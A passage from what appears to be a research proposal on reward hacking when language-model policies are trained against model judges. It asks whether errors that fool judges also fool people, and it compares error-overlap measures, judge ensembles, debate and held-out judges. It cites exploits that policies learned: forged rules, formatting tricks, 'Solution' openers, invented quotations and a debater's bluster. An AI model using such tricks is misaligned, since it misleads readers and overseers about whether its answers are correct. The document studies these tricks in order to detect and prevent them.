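Training wouldn't produce that rise, because the policy can't choose its questions. GRPO compares each answer only with other answers to the same question. If the judge's approval of those answers is unrelated to people's, rewarding the ones it approves leaves human approval at 40%. Researchers should therefore collect several wrong answers to each question and measure whether people and the judge approve the same ones. They can then apply the formula to each question separately, or subtract each question's average approval rates before calculating the overlap.

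### What is known about shared mistakes

Evidence that people and models make similar mistakes comes mostly from tests in which both solve problems. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), changing a single word in a problem about everyday cause and effect led people and language models to fail in similar ways. People's accuracy was moderately consistent when they saw the problems again (a correlation of 0.60), so their errors weren't just lapses of attention. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) found that models and people had a similar mix of error types, but the order of the material affected people more strongly and consistently than it affected models.

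*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) uses a more precise test on 3,202 multiple-choice questions. When a model gets a question wrong, the paper checks whether it picked the same wrong option as most students who erred. This could be a way to screen candidate judges without collecting new student answers, because exam boards already hold them. But the test compares how models and students solve questions, while a judge has to check someone else's answer. A person who would never think of a wrong answer may still accept it when it comes with a good explanation.

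Most evidence on checking answers compares models with one another. Zhou found correlations of 0.29 to 0.38 between three model judges' verdicts on a trained policy's wrong answers. Two other studies suggest that the overlap between models and people is lower. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the judges agreed with one another more than with the reference labels, and language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a judge built in a different way. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), two judges shared about two-thirds of their errors, and both accepted 9.0% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that people had rejected.

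Neither study could show whether judges and people make the same errors, because both studies used human verdicts to define errors. Measuring that overlap requires an answer key that doesn't depend on either group. In *CulturalRiddles*, people disagreed with each other more often about answers on which the judges also disagreed, which suggests that both groups found some of the same answers difficult.

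Models' mistakes may be becoming more alike. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) introduces a measure of shared mistakes called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), which corrects for the agreement that two accurate models would show anyway. By this measure, more capable models make more similar mistakes. Nobody has established whether models' mistakes are also becoming more like people's. If they are, better judges will be harder to fool, but the errors that do fool them will be more likely to fool readers too.

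### When training goes beyond the existing answers

The formula covers selection among answers that the untrained policy already writes. Reinforcement learning can also produce answers that were extremely rare or absent at the start, and the original overlap may not apply to those. The forged platform rules that fooled gpt-oss-120b would probably have been missing from any sample taken before training, so a formula based on that sample would have predicted too much human approval. It would predict too little if the policy learned to invent better evidence than it had offered before.

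Zhou's results allow a rough check, with a Llama model in place of the human evaluator. Before training, the Qwen judge accepted 65% of the policy's wrong answers and the Llama model accepted 48%. These two and a third judge unanimously accepted 44%, so the Llama model must have accepted between 67% and 74% of the wrong answers that the Qwen judge accepted. After one training run, the Qwen judge accepted 91% of wrong answers. If training had only selected for the kinds of wrong answers that the Qwen judge already accepted, the Llama model's rate would have risen to between 62% and 67%, but it reached only 57%. Some of what the policy learned seems to have worked better on the Qwen judge than on the Llama model.

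Other runs gave different results. Over three runs, all three judges accepted an average of 65% of wrong answers, so the Llama model's average must have been at least that high. Training the same starting policy against the same judge can evidently produce wrong answers that another evaluator accepts at different rates from run to run. A prediction based on overlap should therefore include a range, and researchers should test it on several training runs.

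Another comparison can separate what training adds from the effect of selecting answers the judge accepts. If the judge accepts 80% of the trained policy's errors, researchers can assemble a set of the untrained policy's errors, matched question by question, that the judge accepts at the same rate, and show both sets to people. Suppose people approve 40% of the untrained policy's errors overall, 50% of the assembled set and 60% of the trained policy's errors. Selection then explains the rise from 40% to 50%, and the other 10 points come from answers that are more persuasive than the untrained policy's. If people instead approve only 45% of the trained policy's errors, training has moved the policy towards exploits that work better on the judge than on people.

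### Judges matched on accuracy

To find out whether ability or overlap decides the result, researchers need judges that are equally accurate but make different mistakes. They could start with 250 questions and four wrong answers to each. Getting one human verdict on every answer would take 50 hours, at three minutes per answer. Any number of candidate judges can then score the same 1,000 answers, along with a set of correct ones. Researchers should set each judge's cut-off so that it accepts 80% of correct answers, then look for judges of similar size that accept the same share of wrong answers but differ in phi. They should also match the judges' AUCs, since the reward in training may use a judge's full score and not just its verdict.

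Wang's Qwen, Llama and OLMo judges have nearly equal AUCs, so such matches exist, though nobody has measured these judges' overlap with people. The margin of error on each judge's phi would be about 0.07. Picking the judges with the highest and lowest phi from a long list would exaggerate the difference between them, because some judges land at the extremes by chance. Researchers can avoid this by using half of the questions to choose the judges and the other half to measure phi again.

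If no natural pair differs enough, researchers can make one by fine-tuning one copy of a model to approve wrong answers that people approve, and another to approve an equal number of wrong answers that people reject. The copies would be the same size and, if the fine-tuning works, equally accurate. Comparing them would give better evidence of cause and effect than comparing model families, which differ in many other ways. But neither copy would be a general-purpose judge any more. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which Wang also cites, found that policies can hack even accurate mathematics verifiers, especially fine-tuned ones. Researchers would have to check both copies for such weaknesses before training other models against them.

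Repeating the comparison with a smaller and a larger judge gives four judge-trained policies. The table shows the formula's predictions for invented judges. These predictions assume that people approve 40% of the errors of both the untrained policy and the control, and that training continues until the judge accepts 80%.

| Judge | Judge's false approval rate before training | Phi within questions | Predicted human false approval rate after training |
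|---|---|---|---|
| Small, low overlap | 40% | 0.05 | 42% |
| Small, high overlap | 40% | 0.25 | 50% |
| Large, low overlap | 20% | 0.05 | 44% |
| Large, high overlap | 20% | 0.25 | 58% |

If overlap matters, the policy trained against a high-overlap judge should fool people more often than the one trained against a low-overlap judge of the same size, whereas the two should do so equally often if only the judge's ability matters. The formula predicts a larger difference for the large judges because they are stricter, so training has to raise their false approval rate further to reach 80%.

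Detecting the 15-point difference between the large judges would take about 180 independent judgments of wrong answers per policy, and detecting the 8-point difference between the small ones would take about 600. Showing that the first difference is larger than the second would take about 1,700. A team with a limited budget should start with the two large judges.

Several details could spoil the match:

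- **Related models.** *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges often accept wrong answers they would have given themselves, especially from models by the same provider. The policy should come from a different family than any of the judges.
- **Unequal conditions.** The judges and people should receive the same material, and people should have the same time limit when researchers measure phi and when they test the trained policies.
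- **A judge that holds out.** Wang's 7-billion-parameter judge levelled off at accepting about half of the wrong answers. The recorded prediction should therefore be the transfer ratio, which researchers can multiply by whatever rise in the judge's rate actually occurs.
- **Too few shared errors.** Four policies and a control may not get enough of the same questions wrong.

Kim and Lee's method offers a way around the shortage of shared errors. They leave one model's answers fixed and train a second model, the translator, to present them in a form that the verifier rates as convincing. In their experiment, the translator kept the original answer 99.8% of the time. Researchers could train one translator against each matched judge, so that people would see the same wrong answers argued in different ways. This would measure persuasion cleanly, but the setup forces the translator to persuade,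 because it couldn't improve its reward by correcting an answer. The result should therefore supplement the experiment with ordinary policies. Kim and Lee ran no human experiments, and it is unknown whether people find the translated solutions easier to judge.

The researchers should publish phi, the predicted transfer ratios and their margins of error before training begins, because a measure that fits existing results may predict new ones poorly. Wang chose one of eight candidate measures, which had a correlation of 0.95 with the fooled fraction in the first eight combinations of judge and policy, compared with 0.76 for AUC. Wang then recorded the measure's predictions for three new judges before looking at their results. Their average error was 0.188, about twice AUC's 0.095, although three judges were too few to show which measure is better. Error overlap might look just as promising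 on the judges used to develop it, so at least some of the matched judges should be ones whose training results nobody has seen.

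## Training against several judges and testing with new ones

Developers who don't trust a single judge can train against several at once, hoping that an answer that fools one will not fool the others. Such an ensemble reduces the reward for exploits that work on only one judge. It may do much less to discourage errors that most judges miss. Readers will miss some of those errors too, and the judges' scores can't show how many.

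### One judge, one family or several

The experiment needs five policies from the same starting model, plus the ground-truth control.

| Judges used in training | How their scores combine |
|---|---|
| One judge, scoring each answer three times | Mean |
| Three judges from one model family | Mean |
| Three judges from one model family | Minimum |
| Three judges from different families | Mean |
| Three judges from different families | Minimum |

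The single judge scores each answer three times because an average of three scores is less noisy than one score, even when all three come from the same model. Without this step, the ensembles would have an advantage unrelated to the variety of their judges.

The mean and the minimum differ most when the judges disagree. Suppose a wrong answer fools one judge and gets scores of 0.95, 0.2 and 0.1. The mean is 0.42 and the minimum is 0.1, so under the minimum the exploit gets a low reward unless it works on all three judges. But a correct answer that one judge wrongly scores low might get 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. Its minimum is also 0.1, so the minimum doesn't favour either answer, whereas the mean favours the correct one (0.63 to 0.42). The judges' scores also need a common scale. Otherwise, the judge that tends to give the lowest scores will nearly always set the minimum, and the policy will in effect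 train against that judge alone.

An ensemble may do well only because it contains one good judge. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that a panel of nine was barely more accurate than its best member, and sometimes less accurate. Researchers should therefore choose judges of similar accuracy, such as the Qwen, Llama and OLMo models in Wang's study, and also train a separate policy against each one alone.

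### Equal compute and equal distance

Three judges cost about three times as much to run as one, and a developer could spend that money on a single larger judge instead. The comparison should include a larger judge that costs as much to run as the ensemble. If it protects people equally well, using a variety of judges has no special value.

The policies should also have moved equally far from the starting model. The usual measure of this distance is the KL divergence. It is the average, over the trained policy's answers, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. At a KL divergence of 3, a typical answer is about 20 times as likely as it was at the start.

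Reward hacking grows as training moves a policy further from its starting point, a distance measured here by KL divergence. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, optimized answers against reward models of different sizes and measured the results with a separate "gold" reward model that stood in for human raters. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then fell. The score from the reward model used in training kept rising. A policy that has moved only a short distance can therefore appear free of hacking, whichever judge it was trained against.

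Keeping a policy close to its starting point can reduce hacking even with the same judge. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a policy trained on grade-school mathematics quickly learned to fool a small judge with extra brackets and HTML tags. A KL divergence penalty prevented most of this. If training against an ensemble merely makes the policy change more slowly, it will also seem to reduce hacking, but the reduction may vanish with longer training.

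The core experiment chooses checkpoints by how far the policy has fooled its judge, but a policy trained against an ensemble may never reach that threshold. Researchers should therefore save checkpoints and show people answers from policies at the same KL divergence. A second comparison at equal compute, using only model verdicts, would show what a developer gets for a fixed budget. Both comparisons should report accuracy alongside KL divergence, because KL divergence counts harmless layout changes as well as new skills and exploits.

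A pilot can compare sets of judges at matched distances from the untrained policy without training anything. Researchers sample 32 answers to each question from that policy, and each set of judges selects the answer it scores highest. The resulting KL divergence from the untrained policy is at most ln 32 − 31/32, or about 2.5, and is nearly the same for every set of judges if ties are rare. People then read the incorrect answers that each set selected. The pilot can't replace training because it can't reveal exploits that are too rare to appear among 32 samples.

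### How hacking can fall without protecting people

The table gives invented results for one judge and three possible results for an ensemble. The ensemble's verdict comes from its judges' combined score, with a cut-off that accepts 80% of correct answers.

| Training | Rise in judge's false approval rate | Rise in people's false approval rate | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 60 points | 12 points | 0.2 |
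| Ensemble removes nearly all exploits | 5 points | 1 point | 0.2 |
| Ensemble removes only exploits that people would reject | 20 points | 10 points | 0.5 |
| Persuasive errors replace the lost exploits | 20 points | 18 points | 0.9 |

If the ensemble's figures are 20 and 10 points, people would still mistakenly approve 50 of every 100 wrong answers, compared with 52 after training against one judge and 40 for the control. The ensemble would have removed mostly errors that people already rejected. A developer without human verdicts would see hacking fall by two-thirds and think the problem was mostly solved.

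The result in the last row is worse for readers than training against one judge, although the judge's figure is the same as in the row above. This could happen if blocking crude tricks pushes the policy towards persuasive ones, as repeated patching might.

The transfer ratio is a poor measure of safety here. It rises from 0.2 to 0.5 when the ensemble removes only the exploits that people would reject, even though people are slightly better off. Researchers should use the human false approval rate to judge which training method is safer.

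Detecting small differences between training methods would be very expensive, because telling whether wrong answers fool people 50% or 52% of the time would take nearly 10,000 independent judgments of wrong answers per policy. About 480 would be enough to tell 50% from 41%, the rate if the ensemble removed nearly all the exploits. Researchers should therefore test whether the policy trained against each ensemble still fools people more often than the control does, rather than rank ensembles that differ by a few points.

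Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain mathematically why some exploits survive. They divide a judge's error on an answer into a part that all the judges share and a part of its own. With J judges whose own errors are unrelated,

variance of the mean score's error = variance of shared error + (variance of own error) / J

If the judges' shared error has a variance of 1 and each judge's own error has a variance of 3, the error in their average score has a variance of 4 with one judge, 2 with three and 1.3 with ten. This variance never falls below 1, so a policy that searches for high scores can keep exploiting the shared error however many such judges the developer adds.

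Disagreement between the judges doesn't reveal errors they all share. If every judge overrates an answer by two points, the scores are the same as if the answer were two points better. An answer key can expose this error, but it can't show whether people would make it too. For example, a lone brace and an invented quotation might both fool every judge in the ensemble, but only the quotation is likely to fool a reader.

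### What ensemble experiments have found

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, combined several reward models by their mean, by their minimum, and by a score that penalized disagreement among them. Ensembles almost always did better than one reward model. When used only to select the best of many answers, the minimum and the penalized score prevented the gold score from falling, but the mean did not when 25% of the training labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the penalized score reduced the fall, and adding a small penalty on KL divergence eliminated it.

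Ensemble members don't have to be entirely separate. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one reward model with three scoring heads performed similarly to three separate models. However, according to Afrin and Shihab, Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that ensembles worked better when their members already differed before reward-model fine-tuning, though all the members still shared some exploitable failures.

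Gao et al. and Coste et al. both used a gold model as the standard of quality. Their early experiments could therefore show whether an ensemble removed errors that the gold model detected, but not whether it left errors that people would miss.

More recently, *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained a language model against an ensemble of other language models. It started with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and grade-school mathematics. The judges read each solution without the answer key, were asked "Is the answer correct?", and gave the probability of replying "Yes". When the model was its own judge, its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to repeat its final answer or to write that the only logical conclusion was that the answer was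 correct.

Rentschler and Roberts then added three frozen judges from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy had learned to produce formulaic reasoning that most of the judges accepted.

This result is more striking because they averaged the logarithms of the four probabilities, so a strong rejection lowered the combined score more than it would with an ordinary mean. If three judges give 99% and one gives 1%, the ordinary mean is 75%, but averaging the logarithms is equivalent to a score of 31%. Successful exploits therefore had to avoid a strong rejection from any judge. But the ensemble included the policy itself, which kept changing, and all the judges were fairly small. Several strong, frozen judges might take longer to exploit.

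People would probably reject empty reasoning about a grade-school problem, so these exploits may reflect a weakness that models share but people don't. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports a clearer case, in which openers such as "Solution" led many strong judges to accept wrong answers.

A small number of known answers helped more than the extra judges. When Rentschler and Roberts showed the judge the correct answer for 10% of the training problems, accuracy remained stable, and doing so for 1% worked almost as well. These runs appear to have used the policy as its own judge, so the same small share might not be enough for a frozen judge. Showing the judge some correct answers would be a useful extra control, because developers can often check a few answers even when they can't check them all.

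Two studies measured how much independent information a panel contains. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1) × average correlation)

For ten judges this gives about 3.5. If every added judge had the same correlation with the rest, the effective number could not exceed 1/0.21, or about 4.8. For nine judges, Kohli got a lower figure of about 2.0 to 2.5. Hossain and colleagues found stronger correlations among the most accurate frontier judges, including those from different providers. Choosing judges from three companies may therefore add less protection than a developer expects.

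These correlations come from answers that nobody had optimized to fool the panel. In a test closer to training, Afrin and Shihab formed all 31 possible panels from five judges and had each panel choose among answers from a small model. With 32 candidates for each of 120 mathematics problems, the full panel chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Using the judges' minimum score was not clearly better than using their mean. Only 3% of the candidates were correct, so the panels had few correct answers to find, and no people rated the answers.

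Researchers can test the shared-weakness explanation by planting a flaw in the judges, such as the 0.5 bonus that Wang and colleagues gave to answers with a chosen feature. In an ensemble of three, a bonus in one judge raises the mean by only 0.17 and can't raise the minimum above the lower of the other two scores. A bonus in all three raises both the mean and the minimum by 0.5. If the feature is an invented reference, which may also impress readers, a bonus in all three judges should raise people's false approval rate much more than a bonus in one. If the feature is an odd phrase, neither setup should mislead people.

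### Giving the policy an opponent

Another way to strengthen the reward is to have a second player look for mistakes. In an August 2026 study from Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues used a form of debate. One player, Alice, solves a mathematics problem, and another, Bob, reads her solution and argues that it is wrong. The frozen judge reads both before voting on Alice's answer. Alice's reward is still the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the remaining share. The same policy learns both roles.

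With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, whereas without Bob it peaked at 72.6% and then fell. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge-only policy and the ground-truth control (2.1 of 4.7 points). Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

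Some of the stability could come from slower training, since the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. A comparison at equal KL divergence would show how much this mattered. It is less clear that slower training alone would explain the higher peak.

Bob also learned to exploit the judge. He pointed out real gaps in Alice's reasoning, but he also quibbled over the wording of problems, and as training went on he rarely conceded that a solution was right. Instructing him to confirm correct solutions did not change what he learned. In a post about the study, Kenton and colleagues describe him using bold type and capitals and claiming that solutions contained a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". Against a weakened judge, he invented quotations from Alice's solution. In preliminary runs without a word limit, he won almost every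 debate, so the researchers limited his critiques to 150 words. The limit may also have kept him from explaining some subtle mistakes.

No people evaluated the solutions, so the effect on readers is unknown. The threat of criticism may have taught Alice to avoid errors that people would otherwise approve. Or the remaining errors may be hard to expose in 150 words, and readers would also struggle to see those. At their peaks, the judge-only policy got about 27 of every 100 problems wrong and the debate policy about 25. If people approved 52% of the judge-only policy's errors and 56% of the debate policy's, they would accept about 14 wrong answers from each.

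Evidence about people comes from Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used two-option questions about stories that the arguing models could read and the judges couldn't. In a debate, two models argued for different answers. In consultancy, the comparison condition, one model argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. The judges could rely on quotations that an automatic check had verified.

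Khan and colleagues made the models more persuasive without training them. A model wrote up to 16 versions of each argument, and another model, which like the judge hadn't read the story, picked the one most likely to convince a judge. In consultancy, this helped wrong arguments more than right ones, and the model judges became less accurate. In debates, it helped the side with the right answer more, and the model judges became more accurate. The debate result also held for judges whose preferences had played no part in the selection.

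| Judges | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The human figures show how often people picked the correct answer when the arguments came from highly persuasive models. Like the model judges, people did better with an opponent present, and one-sided arguments for wrong answers misled them more. But these results compare consultancy with debate, not persuasive consultants with ordinary ones, so they don't show whether selecting arguments to please a model made people err more often. Showing people the first version of each argument and the best of 16 would be an easy way to test this.

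The 88% also isn't a forecast for the policy that Kenton and colleagues trained. Khan and colleagues' participants read both sides, whereas developers who train with debate would keep only Alice's solution. A human study should therefore randomly assign people to read the solution alone or with Bob's critique. It should count wrongly rejected solutions as well as wrongly approved ones, because Bob's bluster could lead people to reject correct solutions. The judge should also grade the solutions without the critique, so that researchers can compare its false approval rate with that of people who read only the solutions.

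### What held-out judges can show

A held-out judge is one whose verdicts were not used in training. It can help researchers see how far an exploit spreads, and it costs much less than a human panel. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers to new prompts every 20 training steps. A widening gap between their scores suggests that the policy is learning to exploit the training judge, whereas a constant gap may mean only that one judge is more lenient.

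The held-out judge should come from a different model family than the policy and every training judge. Researchers also shouldn't use it to choose checkpoints or prompts, because that would select for policies that do well on it.

When a policy has learned to fool its training judge, a held-out judge narrows the explanation but doesn't reveal how people will react.

| What fools the training judge | Held-out judge's false approval rate | People's false approval rate |
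|---|---|---|
| A quirk of that judge | No rise | No rise |
| A weakness that models share | Rise | No rise |
| A weakness that models and people share | Rise | Rise |
| An error that the held-out judge catches but people miss | No rise | Rise |

A rise in how often the held-out judge is fooled after training doesn't show that people are fooled more often, and the lack of a rise doesn't rule it out.

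In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025) give a likely example of a weakness that models share and people don't. They used scores from a judge, Cohere's Command R+, to train a small model to write instructions for a second model, which then answered the user. The second model stayed frozen.

The instructions raised the scores that one answering model received from all four judges, including three that were not used in training. People's ratings hardly changed.

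| Evaluator | Ordinary answers | Answers written with trained instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Command R+ (used in training) | 7.29 | 7.93 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.58 | 8.07 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.40 | 6.71 |
| Claude Haiku | 9.02 | 9.44 |
| People | 6.22 | 6.24 |

The trained instructions did not make the answers more accurate. On mathematics and reasoning questions, accuracy across the answering models was 44.2% with the instructions and 45.9% without them. The training judge still gave the answers higher scores, even though it could see a reference answer. Alazraki and colleagues suggest that the judge was responding to tidier layout, with separate paragraphs and explanatory headings. Annotators who knew about the possible attacks flagged these answers as suspicious about as often as ordinary ones (14% and 12%).

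A researcher who used the three new model judges in place of people would have concluded that the gain was general. Still, the human ratings don't rule out transfer to people. People labelled 49% of the ordinary answers "good" and 47% of the others, but with 240 labels for each, the margin of error on the difference is at least 9 points. The ratings also combine correct and wrong answers, so people could have approved more of the wrong answers while rating the correct ones lower. Splitting the existing ratings by correctness would give a first estimate of how often people approved wrong answers.

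Using a stronger model as the judge doesn't solve this problem. The fake refusals in Liu and colleagues' study fooled both the small judge used in training and the gold-standard judge. A very strong judge's false approval rate can also understate how often people are fooled. If the judge catches every arithmetic slip, its rate will stay low while readers with three minutes approve many of the answers it rejects.

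A held-out judge's verdict can also depend on the prompt. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 compare a model's answers to medical questions before and after it was trained with a strong judge. When given a rubric, the panel of three judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without a rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. A researcher could get either result by choosing the prompt, and neither shows which answers people would approve.

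Held-out judges may also give conflicting scores. Afrin and Shihab compared two from different model families and found that their scores had a correlation of 0.42 on grade-school mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where researchers most need a substitute for an answer key. The negative correlation means that answers one judge scored higher tended to get slightly lower scores from the other.

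Held-out judges are therefore most useful for deciding where to spend human time. They can grade thousands of answers at every checkpoint, and people can then judge a random sample from each policy. The sample must include answers that the held-out judge rejected, or it will miss errors that fool people but not the judge.

### New tasks and new prompts

A policy trained on competition mathematics might learn a few persuasive shortcuts that mislead people only on similar problems, or it might learn a general habit of sounding certain when it is wrong. The general habit would be more worrying, because people ask about many subjects that developers don't train on.

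Existing studies suggest that what a policy learns from a judge carries over to questions it was not trained on. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the policy's reward on new problems of the same kind was close to its reward on the training problems. The gap between the two was much larger for the policy trained on correct answers. Alazraki and colleagues trained on one collection of questions and tested on two others. On the collection less similar to the training questions, where scores run from 0 to 100, the trained instructions raised the training judge's score by 3.5 points and the score from GPT-4, another new judge, by 1.2 points.

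The damage from training against a weak judge can also carry over to another benchmark. Mahmoud and colleagues tested their medical policies on HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by doctors. The policy trained with a weak judge improved until step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with a strong judge kept improving. None of these tests measured how often people approved wrong answers.

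Researchers can vary the subject and the prompt independently to test whether a habit is general or tied to the training format. The training prompt might include instructions to number the steps and box the final answer, along with a note that a grader will check it. A new prompt could phrase the same question as an ordinary user would. The table shows invented figures for transfer, measured against a ground-truth control that answers the same questions with the same prompt.

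| Test questions and prompt | If tied to the training prompt | If tied to mathematics | If a general habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New mathematics, training prompt | 12 points | 12 points | 12 points |
| New mathematics, ordinary prompt | 2 points | 11 points | 11 points |
| Science, training prompt | 9 points | 1 point | 9 points |
| Science, ordinary prompt | 1 point | 1 point | 8 points |

Testing only science questions with an ordinary prompt would not show whether the habit is tied to the prompt or to mathematics, because transfer is 1 point in both cases. A developer could try training with more varied prompts if the prompt is responsible, but if mathematics is, every subject used in training needs its own human test.

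The untrained policy should answer all the same questions, because people may have a higher false approval rate in science than in mathematics even before training. Researchers should also check whether a new prompt has shortened the answers. A policy that gives only a final answer has little room to persuade, so transfer could disappear under a prompt that produces short answers and return when a user asks for an explanation. Asking for explanations of similar length in every condition avoids this problem.

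Detecting 10 points of transfer in each of the four combinations of subject and prompt would take about 3,100 independent judgments of wrong answers from the judge-trained policy and its control. At three minutes each, that is 156 hours, not counting judgments of correct answers or of the untrained policy's answers. A team that can run only one test beyond the core experiment should use science questions with an ordinary prompt, because clear transfer there would rule out both narrower explanations.
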